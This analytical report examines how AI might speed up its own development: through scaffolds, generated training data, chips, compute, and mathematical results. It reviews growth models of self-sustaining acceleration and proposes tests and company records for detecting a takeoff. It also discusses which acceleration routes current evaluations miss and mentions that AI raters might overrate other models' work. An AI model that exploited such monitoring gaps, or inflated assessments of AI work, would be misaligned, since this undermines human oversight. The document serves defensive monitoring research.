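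Nobody has publicly identified an AI-discovered material in the hardware that trains or runs AI models. *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023), which announced GNoME, mentions computer chips among the technologies that rely on inorganic crystals, but this was a possible use, not a product. A chip maker might keep such a material secret, but adoption takes so long that it would be surprising if a crystal predicted in 2023 were already in a data centre. This route therefore offers no measured gain to convert into days of algorithmic progress.

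### Why more research labour in semiconductors could matter

AI could also help chip makers by doing more of their ordinary research, even if it doesn't discover a new crystal. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020) found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, the pace known as Moore's law, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

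They describe progress with a simple equation:

growth in transistors per chip = research productivity × number of researchers

Growth stayed at about 35 per cent a year while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, so each researcher's contribution must have fallen to about an eighteenth of its earlier level. Over those roughly four decades, research productivity fell by nearly 7 per cent a year, halving about every ten years. The industry made up for the decline by hiring more people, and AI could add labour much faster than universities can train researchers.

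If AI doubled the research effort and progress rose in proportion, transistor counts would at first double every year. After a year, chips would have 1.41 times as many transistors as they would otherwise have had. If usable compute rose by the same factor at no extra cost, the gain would equal about 115 days of algorithmic progress at threefold yearly growth (r = 3), or 55 days at tenfold growth. This is far more than the savings from AlphaEvolve's deployment at Google, which were worth at most six days. The gain could also recur each year, although it would shrink as the remaining problems got harder.

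The estimate is probably too high for AI labour alone. Bloom and colleagues calculate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so their count also reflects money spent on laboratories and equipment. Doubling only the labour would leave the same amount of equipment for testing ideas. Additional researchers may also duplicate each other's work, and more transistors don't always provide proportionally more useful compute. Even so, the calculation suggests that a broad increase in semiconductor research could matter more than any one discovery. The size of the effect depends on spillovers between research sectors, which have to be estimated using growth models.

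### Mathematics without a laboratory

Unlike a new material, a mathematical result does not have to be synthesised or manufactured. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most compute-intensive service, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each family corresponds to one problem, the model produced results that OpenAI considered worth publishing for about 9 per cent of the problems.

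OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on that manuscript. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative said that OpenAI had released about half the results without full verification. The independent group of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on the release has not endorsed the findings.

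About 42 per cent of the main results have a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). This check makes a hidden logical error very unlikely, provided the formal statement matches the original problem. Lean doesn't establish whether a result is new or important, so novelty needs a separate check. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems when it had only found existing solutions, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

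If each family has one main result, about 215 results still lack a Lean version. A single expert checking one a month would need 18 years. Unclear writing makes checking harder. A mathematician quoted in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) found one paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Checking has thus become the slow part of mathematical discovery too, but AI can speed it up. OpenAI says its model took 88 hours to find its claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns fluid motion, and another 17 to formalise and verify it.

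Some of the results come from fields close to machine learning, but none is publicly known to have made a model cheaper to train or run. The clearest candidate for doing so is a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in theoretical computer science, which is about how hard it is to find good approximate solutions. If the conjecture is true, and P and NP differ as researchers generally assume, no fast algorithm for splitting a network into two groups can guarantee more than about 88 per cent of the maximum possible number of connections between them. This would be a worst-case limit on algorithms rather than a faster algorithm, and training methods only have to work well on the data that developers use.

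Earlier results have a similarly uncertain connection to AI self-improvement. GPT-6 Astra produced work on high-dimensional geometry and coding theory, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). Machine learning uses ideas from both fields, but a theorem in either need not suggest a better way to train a model. AlphaEvolve's faster method for multiplying small matrices is closer to what AI hardware does, though Google has not reported using it in production.

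A useful mathematical result could be used in AI development much sooner than a new material. A developer could program the resulting algorithm in days, test it on small models and include it in the next large training run. The developer wouldn't need a finished proof, because tests would show whether the algorithm reduced the compute needed for training.

Mathematics may already help AI more as training material than as a source of algorithms. Reinforcement learning needs automatic checking, and Lean can supply it for problems far harder than short Python programs. Jeremy Avigad, a mathematician and philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, said in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that companies see the combination of machine learning and mathematical precision as the key to general intelligence. The 722 manuscripts can't show how far training on proofs improves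 a model's other abilities.

Existing tests cover some of the skills needed for the discovery step. One MLE-bench competition involves predicting the energies of possible transparent conductors, a small version of GNoME's task, and mathematics benchmarks would detect better proofs. But GNoME is a specialised network, so a test of general-purpose agents could miss progress in systems like it. None of these tests measures whether a discovery is eventually used in a chip or a training run.

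## Which omissions matter most for detecting a takeoff

A takeoff is a period in which AI capability rises much faster than before because AI is improving AI. A route that the usual tests miss matters most for detecting a takeoff if its gains are large, reach the next AI system quickly, make further gains easier, and cannot be seen from outside the company. The table compares the six routes on these points and expresses gains as equivalent algorithmic progress, assuming that algorithmic efficiency triples each year.

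| Route | Gain so far, and ceiling | Delay | Does it compound? | Would a research suite register it? | Can outsiders see it another way? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better scaffolds | Large over a plain model, probably much smaller over today's best scaffold; the weights limit the rest | Days | Unproven; swap tests give mixed results | Only if evaluators rerun it in the new scaffold | Only if the company releases the scaffold |
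| Generated training data | About as good as curated data for small models; unknown at the frontier | Weeks to months, until the next training run ends | Plausible, on weak evidence | Partly: the next model scores higher, but nobody can tell why | Barely |
| More from existing machines | Days of progress per measured gain; low ceiling | Days to months | Weakly | Kernels yes, fleet-wide savings no | Only through company announcements |
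| Better chips | Weeks of progress at most from one redesign; high ceiling over many generations | About two years | Probably, one chip generation at a time | No | Yes, from specifications and benchmarks, but late |
| More compute | Over a year of progress from one year's growth in Anthropic's research spending; money, factories and electricity set the ceiling | 12 to 18 months for new capacity, days for moving existing machines | Yes, through sales, though investors supply part of the money | No, because suites fix the budget | Mostly, from accounts and construction sites |
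| Faster progress in other sciences | No measured gain; possibly a very high ceiling | Years for materials, weeks or months for algorithms | Possibly, through semiconductor research | Hardly | Discoveries yes, their use in AI often not |

Buying compute has produced the largest measured gain, but outsiders can track most of the spending in company accounts. Generated data takes effect faster and leaves almost no public trace, though nobody outside the companies knows how much it contributes. Savings on existing machines are also hard to see from outside, but they eventually run out. Knowing when gains start to produce further gains helps in comparing these routes.

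### When feedback loops sustain themselves

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes AI development as a network of feedback loops and works out how strong the loops must be for progress to keep speeding up. It builds the network from elasticities, which measure the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 per cent change in one input.

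In the core loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI improves algorithms faster. A loop's strength is the product of the elasticities along it. If a 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency makes AI 2 per cent more capable, and a 1 per cent gain in capability speeds up algorithmic improvement by 0.3 per cent, the loop's strength is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. The strengths of several loops add together, after an adjustment for how much harder new ideas become to find.

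The critical value is 1, where a 1 per cent rise in efficiency raises the monthly amount of new improvement by 1 per cent and the percentage growth rate stays steady. If new improvement rises by only 0.6 per cent, it becomes a slightly smaller share of the total, so the growth rate falls. Above 1, growth speeds up even if human labour, compute and every other outside input stop growing. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. They prefer this term to "recursive self-improvement", which some people use for any feedback at all and others only for full automation.

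To put a number on the core loop, they multiply three quantities:

core loop = return to research × extra research effort per unit of capability × extra capability from better algorithms

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both appear to have grown about threefold a year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks. The index rises by about 6.5 points whenever training compute grows 2.7-fold, and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. The loop therefore reaches 1 if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15 per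 cent more productive.

The estimate of the actual gain comes from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Studies from early 2025 had found no clear benefit from AI, and Claude models gained 16 points between those studies and the survey. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). That puts the core loop at 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6.

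### How far to trust the estimate

In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration. Different defensible inputs give very different results. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers estimated their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times, and estimates of algorithmic progress that range up to tenfold a year. The table shows the core loop recalculated for these values, with research effort still growing threefold a year.

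| Productivity gain over 16 points | Core loop if efficiency grows threefold a year | Core loop if efficiency grows tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 times | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 4 times | 0.6 | 1.2 |

With the highest values for both, the core loop alone is self-sustaining. That combination is unlikely, because Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very probably too high. People tend to overestimate how much a tool helps them, and coding four times as fast doesn't make the whole research effort four times as large. If labour makes up a third of that effort and experiments the rest, a fourfold gain in labour gives a core loop of only about 0.2.

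Averaging over 16 points creates an error in the other direction, because it understates the recent gain per point if that gain has been rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last eight points, productivity would have risen by 19 per cent per point, well past the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

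They also offer a way to estimate the same quantity from spending. Research effort should respond more strongly to better models when a company spends a larger share of its research budget on running them. An older study of the trade-off between training and run-time compute implies a response of 0.15 to 0.3 times that share. Even at the upper value, the share would have to exceed one half for the response to reach the threshold. No developer publishes this share. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, but it didn't give the starting level, so the current share could be small or large.

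So 0.6 is a reasonable central guess for the two years up to mid-2026, but it doesn't establish how strong the loop is now.

### Adding the economic loops

The 0.6 covers only the core loop. Better AI also earns money, which buys compute and data. More compute for training directly makes the next model more capable, and more for experiments and running AI researchers speeds up work on algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues include these economic loops in their full condition but leave them out of the calibration, partly for simplicity and partly because they expect these loops to be slower.

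For illustration, suppose that each extra point of capability raises a developer's income by 3.8 per cent and that the developer's compute grows in proportion. The loop through training compute then has a strength of 0.038 × 6.5, or about 0.25. If compute also makes up 80 per cent of the research budget, the loop through experiments and AI researchers adds 80 per cent of that, or 0.20. Together with the core loop:

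0.60 + 0.25 + 0.20 = 1.05

The three together are just enough to sustain an acceleration, though none of them would be enough alone. Someone who measured only the core loop would find it 40 per cent short of the threshold and might wrongly conclude that an acceleration could not be sustained.

The 3.8 per cent is an assumption, and nobody has measured the true value. Epoch AI finds that the revenue of AI companies has grown about threefold a year. Some of that growth would have come without better models, as customers found uses for the ones they had, so dividing revenue growth by capability growth would overstate how much better models raise revenue. The condition also assumes that twice the money buys twice the compute, which isn't true for the industry as a whole while chips are scarce.

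If the core loop's true strength is 0.2, the same economic loops bring the total to only 0.65. Leaving money out of the calibration therefore changes the conclusion only when the core loop is already fairly strong.

### Crossing 1 says nothing about speed

A total strength above 1 means that growth accelerates, but just above 1 the acceleration is slight. In a simplified case with one loop, suppose algorithmic efficiency starts out tripling each year. With a strength of exactly 1, growth stays at that rate and a thousandfold improvement takes 6.3 years. It takes 7.5 years with a strength of 0.95, 5.3 years with 1.05, and less than two years with 1.5.

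A dangerous acceleration can also happen when the loop's strength is below 1. Suppose a company automates most of its research and progress immediately becomes five times as fast, but the loop has a strength of only 0.6, so the speedup fades. Efficiency would still rise tenfold in about 8 months instead of 25, and it would still be growing at twice the normal rate at the end of that period. An evaluator concerned with whether safeguards can keep up should care more about those months than about whether the acceleration would continue forever.

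Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth models neglect the generation time, the time it takes to go once around the self-improvement loop. Suppose that four successive generations of AI improve on the one before by factors of 2, 4, 8 and 16, for a total improvement of 1,024-fold. This takes one year if each generation takes three months, but eight years if each takes two years, which is roughly how long a generation takes when the improvement has to pass through a new chip. Some models predict growth towards infinity at a finite date, which would require the generation time to shrink rapidly towards zero.

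Ord also shows that growth can outpace every exponential curve without ever reaching a singularity. The usual equations make the speed of progress proportional to a power of current capability, so any growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. But that form is a mathematical convenience, and slightly different equations allow faster-than-exponential growth without one.

### Full automation of software and a little elsewhere

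Cunningham and colleagues take their treatment of several loops from *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026). The paper models research as a network in which progress in one sector can help research in others. In one simulation, where AI does all the research on software and automation elsewhere is only 5 per cent, growth becomes explosive within six years.

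Five per cent can be enough to matter, as an example with two sectors shows. Suppose that software's own loop has a strength of 0.9 and the rest of the economy's has a strength of 0.7. Software falls short of 1 by 0.1 and the rest by 0.3, and the product of these gaps is 0.03. Suppose also that a 1 per cent improvement in software speeds up progress elsewhere by 0.1 per cent, and a 1 per cent improvement elsewhere speeds up software progress by 0.4 per cent. The product of these cross-effects is 0.04. Acceleration sustains itself in such a system when the product of the cross-effects exceeds the product of the gaps, so these two sectors sustain it together, although neither would alone. If software's own loop had a strength of 0.6 instead, the product of the gaps would be 0.12, and the same cross-effects would be far too weak to sustain acceleration.

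The six-year figure depends on several strong assumptions. The largest is that software research is fully automated, which no developer claims to have achieved. The six years presumably start only once that happens.

In the model, as Ord describes it, AI can do research as well as a person, and the amount of AI labour is the available compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Better software therefore means more workers of the same quality. This probably makes the result too cautious, since a company could also build smarter AI. But in the equations Ord sets out, research labour alone drives progress, with no separate term for experiments. If experiments limit progress, adding AI workers helps much less.

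The simulation also leaves out delays. Its equation feeds capability back continuously, with no two-year wait for a chip or queue for a grid connection. Such delays wouldn't necessarily prevent an acceleration, but they could stretch six years into many more. The simulation's timing is therefore less useful for detection than its finding that, once software research is mostly automated, small amounts of automation in other sectors can decide whether progress keeps accelerating. Tests of machine-learning research don't cover those sectors.

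### Three types of intelligence explosion

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sorts the possible loops by how long they take and when AI is likely to take them over. Forethought describes its estimates as very rough. An order of magnitude here means a factor of ten in effective compute, which combines the amount of compute with how well the software uses it.

| Loop | What AI would automate | Main delay | Chance that this loop alone accelerates | Room for improvement |
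|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | The work of AI researchers | About three months to train a new model | About 50% | About 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | Research at chip designers, factories and equipment makers | Many months to adopt new technology and make the chips | About 65% | About 6 orders of magnitude |
| Chip production | All work in building and running chip factories | Years to build a factory | About 80% | About 5 orders of magnitude using energy on Earth |

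Forethought expects AI to take over these loops in the order the table lists them. Software research happens entirely on computers, and AI companies produce the necessary training data themselves. Chip research depends more on specialised knowledge that people at other companies pass on to each other, and its experiments need physical equipment. Building factories would require good robots, and AI has progressed slowly in robotics.

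A software intelligence explosion would need only the software loop. If that loop is too weak, progress could still accelerate once AI also does chip research. Forethought calls this an AI-technology explosion and puts the chance of acceleration at 75 per cent. The chance rises to 90 per cent for a full-stack explosion, in which AI and robots also do the physical work. These percentages assume that AI has taken over the relevant work and that regulation or conflict doesn't interfere. The optimism about chips has some basis, because doubling hardware research has historically led to about five doublings in computing power per dollar. The estimate for software rests on thinner data, and the figures for room to improve are little more than informed guesses about physical limits.

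Scaffolds, generated data and efficiency gains on existing machines belong to the software loop. Chip design and most materials research belong to the chip technology loop, although Forethought thinks basic materials science contributes only a small part of progress in chips. None of the three loops covers a company selling access to its models and buying more chips with the income, which is already happening and doesn't require robots.

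Forethought's gradual scenario would be the hardest to notice. Neither software nor chip technology is enough to cause an explosion in this scenario, and a full-stack explosion begins at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and speeds up over many years. Test scores would rise at a familiar rate at first, while the growth in chip production that would later speed up progress was already under way. In the bumpy scenario, software progress surges by about three orders of magnitude and then slows. An evaluator who tracked only software could mistake the slowdown for the end of the danger.

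### The defence of narrow tests

Someone who defends the current tests can accept all of this and still reply that the software loop comes first and is the fastest, so a warning system with limited resources should watch the place where trouble can arise within months. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, conclude that this loop might be enough by itself to cause an intelligence explosion, since the evidence suggests that it could overcome diminishing returns. The forecast *AI 2027* describes such an explosion in detail, and *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) gives about a 20 per cent chance that one would be faster than that forecast's median scenario.

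Generally capable models also tend to do well on any hard test. A model that can design chips or negotiate a contract for compute will usually write good training code too, and a model trained on better data or more compute will score higher on research tests. If evaluators tested every new model on the same scale, an acceleration by any route would eventually appear as a steeper rise in scores.

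This defence is largely sound for the core loop. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. The core loop depends only on narrow capabilities, which research suites measure. The economic loops depend on broad capabilities, so income and compute can grow quickly while research scores hardly change.

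The opposite mismatch could cause a false alarm. As with AlphaEvolve's kernel, speeding up one part of training saves at most that part's share of the compute, so progress can surge and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues expect these spurts because AI is likely to be much better at the parts of research that a computer can check easily than at the rest. A test suite made up of those parts would clearly show a spurt but couldn't show that it was about to end.

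Scores also come late, because a model's score reflects the data and compute that already went into it. A company may then use the model internally for months before outsiders can test it. To get a warning, evaluators need to see the inputs improving before the next model exists. A high score in research does provide early warning for the core loop, since it suggests that the model can help build its successor. But evaluators can't learn from that score that a company has just doubled its compute or built a much better collection of training environments.

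Specialised systems weaken the argument from general ability. A suite for general-purpose agents can't measure progress in GNoME or AlphaChip, because each does only one job. AlphaEvolve used ordinary Gemini models, but it would not have changed Gemini's score on such a suite. Specialised systems have so far contributed little measurable capability to later AI, so this gap is more a reason to keep monitoring them than evidence that the tests have already missed an acceleration.

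### The dispute over compute bottlenecks

The case for watching mainly software is much weaker if the software loop can't run far without more compute, as Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in a 2025 post for Epoch AI. AI researchers have to test their ideas in experiments, which need compute. If the supply of compute stays fixed, adding more and better AI researchers will eventually leave them waiting for results.

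How soon this happens depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is below 1, the scarcer input limits output no matter how much of the other is added. Nobody had a good estimate for AI research, so Erdil and Barnett pointed to an estimate of about 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing. They concluded that, at that value, a software explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

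Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reconstructs the calculation. If labour and compute carry equal weight, the value from manufacturing means that unlimited AI labour could make software progress at most about six times as fast as it is now. Other estimates from economics give limits between 2 and 100 times. Davidson, who wrote the piece, thinks limits below 10 are implausible and offers several reasons why AI research should be less constrained than a factory:

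- When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same compute runs twice as many experiments at a given level of capability.
- Economists estimate the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones, although intelligence is especially valuable in research.
- The estimates come from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold, while an explosion would change it many thousandfold.
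- Given time, producers reorganise their work to suit the inputs they have, and AI researchers might do so within weeks.

A sceptic can answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest training runs count, since small ones can mislead. Better algorithms don't increase the number of these large experiments, because the largest runs grow too. Davidson replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade without slowing algorithmic progress. This is probably his best argument, but research staff also grew quickly during that decade, which may have hidden the effect of having fewer experiments.

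Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from AI company data. They used 27 annual observations across OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in that period. If companies responded by using far more compute per researcher, the two inputs are good substitutes.

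Whitfill and Wu first estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour at 2.58, which means that the two replace each other easily. But that calculation treats all compute alike. When they counted near-frontier experiments instead, the estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one can't be distinguished from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The estimates differ because a unit of compute became cheaper, while a near-frontier experiment became more expensive as the largest models grew rapidly.

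We can't tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of the compute used for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10 per cent. A wrong ratio wouldn't bias the results if it were equally wrong for every company and year, but Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate for near-frontier experiments could be badly off if the ratio changed over time.

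Whitfill and Wu also derive the conditions for a software explosion in each case. If compute and labour are good substitutes, an explosion is possible when returns to research are high enough. If they aren't, each improvement in algorithms would have to make the next one so much easier to find that human researchers could have produced an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible.

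Some newer evidence supports the sceptics. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress nearly stopped once they had spent a few thousand dollars per run, while people kept making gains at a cost of about $2,500 per 1 per cent. The agents' results come from a single run, and newer agents may do better.

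Many past algorithmic gains seem to have worked much better at large scale, which is another reason for doubt. In an extreme case, an improvement has no effect until a company has the compute to use it, so AI researchers with fixed compute would soon get stuck. But researchers may have found algorithms of this kind because they expected more compute every year. With a fixed supply, they might look for different ones.

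Davidson puts the chance of a software explosion despite these limits at 10 to 40 per cent. He defines an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware. Smaller accelerations are more likely, and some would be dangerous. Erdil and Barnett expect the process to fizzle out by the time it has produced a tenfold gain, but even that gain equals about two years of progress at threefold yearly growth. If it came within a few months, safety testing would have trouble keeping up. So narrow tests of software remain necessary even if the sceptics are right.

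The missing routes matter whether or not compute is the bottleneck. If it is, anything that supplies more compute has a larger effect, such as income from customers, better chips or less waste in data centres. If it isn't, part of the reason, according to Davidson, is that AI can improve by methods that don't need large experiments, such as scaffolds and a cycle in which models generate data for their successors. Research suites cover these methods poorly too.

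### Which gaps to close first

Model-generated training data is probably the most serious omission for early warning. It can affect the next model within a single training run, plausibly improves as models improve, and leaves outsiders almost nothing to observe. The size of its effect is also uncertain, so a company could get a large gain from it without anyone else knowing that such gains were possible. Private scaffolds are only a slightly less serious omission. They take effect even faster, but an evaluator with access to the company's own scaffold could detect most of the benefit by rerunning an existing test suite.

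A lab can get more compute for research by buying new capacity or by moving existing machines from customers to research. New capacity is the largest source of growth in compute, and it is visible a year or more ahead in contracts, accounts and building sites. Leaving it out of research tests does little harm as long as somebody combines those records with the test results. Moving existing machines is harder to detect, because it may not appear in any public record for months.

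Omitting chips and materials matters less for detection, because advances in them take long enough to have an effect that outsiders have time to notice. These advances matter more for judging whether an acceleration will last. A software surge that would otherwise fade after a year could continue if much better chips were due to arrive by then. A mathematical result that leads directly to a better training algorithm is more urgent to detect than other scientific advances, because a developer could use it within weeks and keep it secret.

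The failure to measure savings on existing machines is the least urgent omission to fix, because those savings are limited. But gains from different routes multiply. If a company improved its data, scaffolds, use of existing machines and division of compute by the equivalent of 20 per cent more compute each, it would roughly double its effective compute, though each change might look too small to report.

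## Tests and company records that would cover the missing routes

Three kinds of measurement could fill most of these gaps. A capability test gives a model a task and scores the result. A team trial compares how much people get done with and without AI. A company record tracks what happens inside a developer, such as how the developer divides its compute. The table gives practical examples for each route.

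| Route | Capability test | Team trial | Company record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better scaffolds | An existing suite rerun in the company's own scaffold; a swap test for the ability to improve it | Little need | Scores of successive scaffold versions |
| Generated training data | RSIBench-Data | Two teams build data for the same small model | Compute spent on generating data |
| More from existing machines | Kernel tasks; scheduling of invented workloads | Two teams tune the same program | Idle capacity; share of peak speed reached |
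| Better chips | OpenAI's processor-design test | Two teams redesign the same circuit | Design times and circuit sizes, mostly at suppliers |
| More compute | RepliBench, for agents acting alone | Unsuitable | Accounts, contracts, and the split between research and customers |
| Faster progress in other sciences | Proofs and predicted materials | Possible but slow | A list of outside results used in each training run |

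### What tests and trials can add

Capability tests can give the earliest warning, because an evaluator can run them before anyone uses the model for real work. But they often soon stop being informative, as most of Anthropic's autonomy evaluations had by the time METR reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark on reproducing results where scores rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to saturation fifteen months later. Tests for the missing routes could stay informative longer if they measured something with no maximum score, such as a kernel's running time or a processor's throughput.

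Models with high scores may also fall short at ordinary work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 trial in which six models did real tasks from Epoch's work. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch's Capabilities Index, but neither they nor the other four models met Epoch's standard for employees.

Team trials come closer to measuring the effect on research. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, which proposes 14 metrics, Chan and colleagues suggest comparing people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI on the same tasks. If AI alone does best, the work is probably close to full automation. If the mixed team does best, people still contribute something, although the reason for the team's advantage depends on how the people and AI worked together.

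Such trials need a lot of expert time. Suppose the time a task takes typically varies by a factor of 2.2 above or below the median. A trial then needs about 62 tasks with AI and 62 without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 1.5-fold speedup at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If a task takes eight hours without AI, the trial requires roughly 830 hours of work. A large developer can easily run one trial. Repeating it for data, kernels and circuits with every new model would be much harder, and a trial that takes two months may end after the next model has arrived.

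Staff surveys are easier to run but provide much weaker evidence. METR (2026) found that the survey in Anthropic's February report provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the coarseness and framing of its questions. METR also objected that the company's argument overlooked the possibility that a large acceleration could come before full automation.

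Even a precise productivity figure for one team doesn't show how fast a whole company is progressing. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets that as a speedup of about 40 times in researchers' labour and guesses that about five times would be enough to double progress. Because these estimates differ by a factor of eight, better trials alone won't establish how fast AI development is accelerating.

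### Records of compute, spending and time

A record of how a company divides its compute would be the most useful addition for covering the missing routes. Chan and colleagues propose seven categories: three stages of training, evaluation, experiments, internal use of models, and service to customers. Such a record would quickly show whether the company had decided to move machines from serving customers to research. It would also give the share of the research budget that goes to running AI workers, which is a required input for growth models.

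None of the seven categories is for generating training data. A company could count a model that writes practice problems under internal use, where it would be mixed with coding agents, or under one of the training stages. A separate category would fix this with little effort, and it would cover the route that outsiders can observe least.

Shares of compute can mislead, however. If internal agents use 5 per cent of a company's compute and a new model does the same work with half as much, their share falls to about 2.5 per cent, although AI does as much of the research as before. The share can also rise because customers buy less. The record should therefore include absolute amounts of compute and some measure of the work completed.

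Companies already track their compute closely, so most of the extra effort would go into sorting jobs consistently. Chan and colleagues consider the data highly sensitive and suggest that governments collect it in confidence, perhaps publishing only industry totals. Outsiders can make rough estimates from spending, but these aren't detailed enough to identify data generation.

The capital share of research spending is easier to obtain. It is the cost of compute for research as a percentage of all research costs. It should rise if AI takes over work from people, but it can also rise because compute becomes more expensive. For example, a company that spends $600 million on compute, $300 million on staff and $100 million on everything else has a capital share of 60 per cent. If the price of compute rises by half, the share rises to 69 per cent without any new automation. Anthropic's expensive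 short-term contracts show that this can happen in practice.

Chan and colleagues mention a broader version, the network-adjusted capital share, which measures how far a process could run without human labour anywhere in its supply chain. Suppose compute takes 80 per cent of a research budget and salaries take the rest. If half the cost of compute pays people at chip designers, factories and power companies, human labour accounts for 60 per cent of the total, and the adjusted share is only 40 per cent. Automating chip design would raise the adjusted share but might leave the ordinary capital share almost unchanged. Calculating the adjusted share would also require cost data from suppliers.

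Records of how researchers spend their time would measure the work more directly. Chan and colleagues suggest software that sorts the activity on a researcher's screen into categories, such as writing code or reviewing AI output. At Anthropic, it could show some engineers writing no code at all. One engineer there hadn't written a line in five months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. To cover the missing routes, the software would need a category for building training data, which the proposed list lacks. If time in that category fell to zero, AI might have taken over the work, or the company might have abandoned it. The software would also miss thinking done away from the computer, and employees may reasonably object to being watched.

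Epoch AI has proposed a standard list of AI research tasks that could make such categories comparable between companies. Developers could use the list in staff surveys and to classify records of how their employees use AI.

Chan and colleagues also propose tracking yearly gains in compute efficiency, which is much the same as algorithmic efficiency. This metric covers most software routes, including better generated data as well as better algorithms, so it could detect an acceleration even if nobody had predicted the source. But it can't identify the source, and a precise estimate may require training models that the company has no other use for.

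As Chan and colleagues acknowledge, many of their metrics show automation only after it has happened. The metrics could also miss a sudden change. If AI already did everything except choose the direction of research, automating that last step would barely affect the figures for spending or time but might greatly speed up progress.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype record of this kind, the R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without a human in the loop. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the upper levels are:

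- AL3, "collaborates": AI does large parts of a task under close human direction.
- AL4, "leads": AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- AL5: AI identifies a problem, decides what to do, and develops, tests and deploys the solution.

The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Over 90 per cent was at AL3 or AL4, and none was at AL5.

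Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk in having AI evaluate AI-generated work. A model might overrate another model's work. The records may also overstate AI's contribution, since an agent logs its steps while people do much of their thinking without writing it down.

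Either problem could distort the size of the rise from almost nothing to 26 per cent, though neither is reason to doubt that a rise occurred. Anthropic could have people rate a random sample of the records without seeing the model's ratings. A sample of 400 would have a margin of error of about four percentage points. Anthropic could also have one fixed model rate the records from every month, so that a change of rater isn't mistaken for a change in the work.

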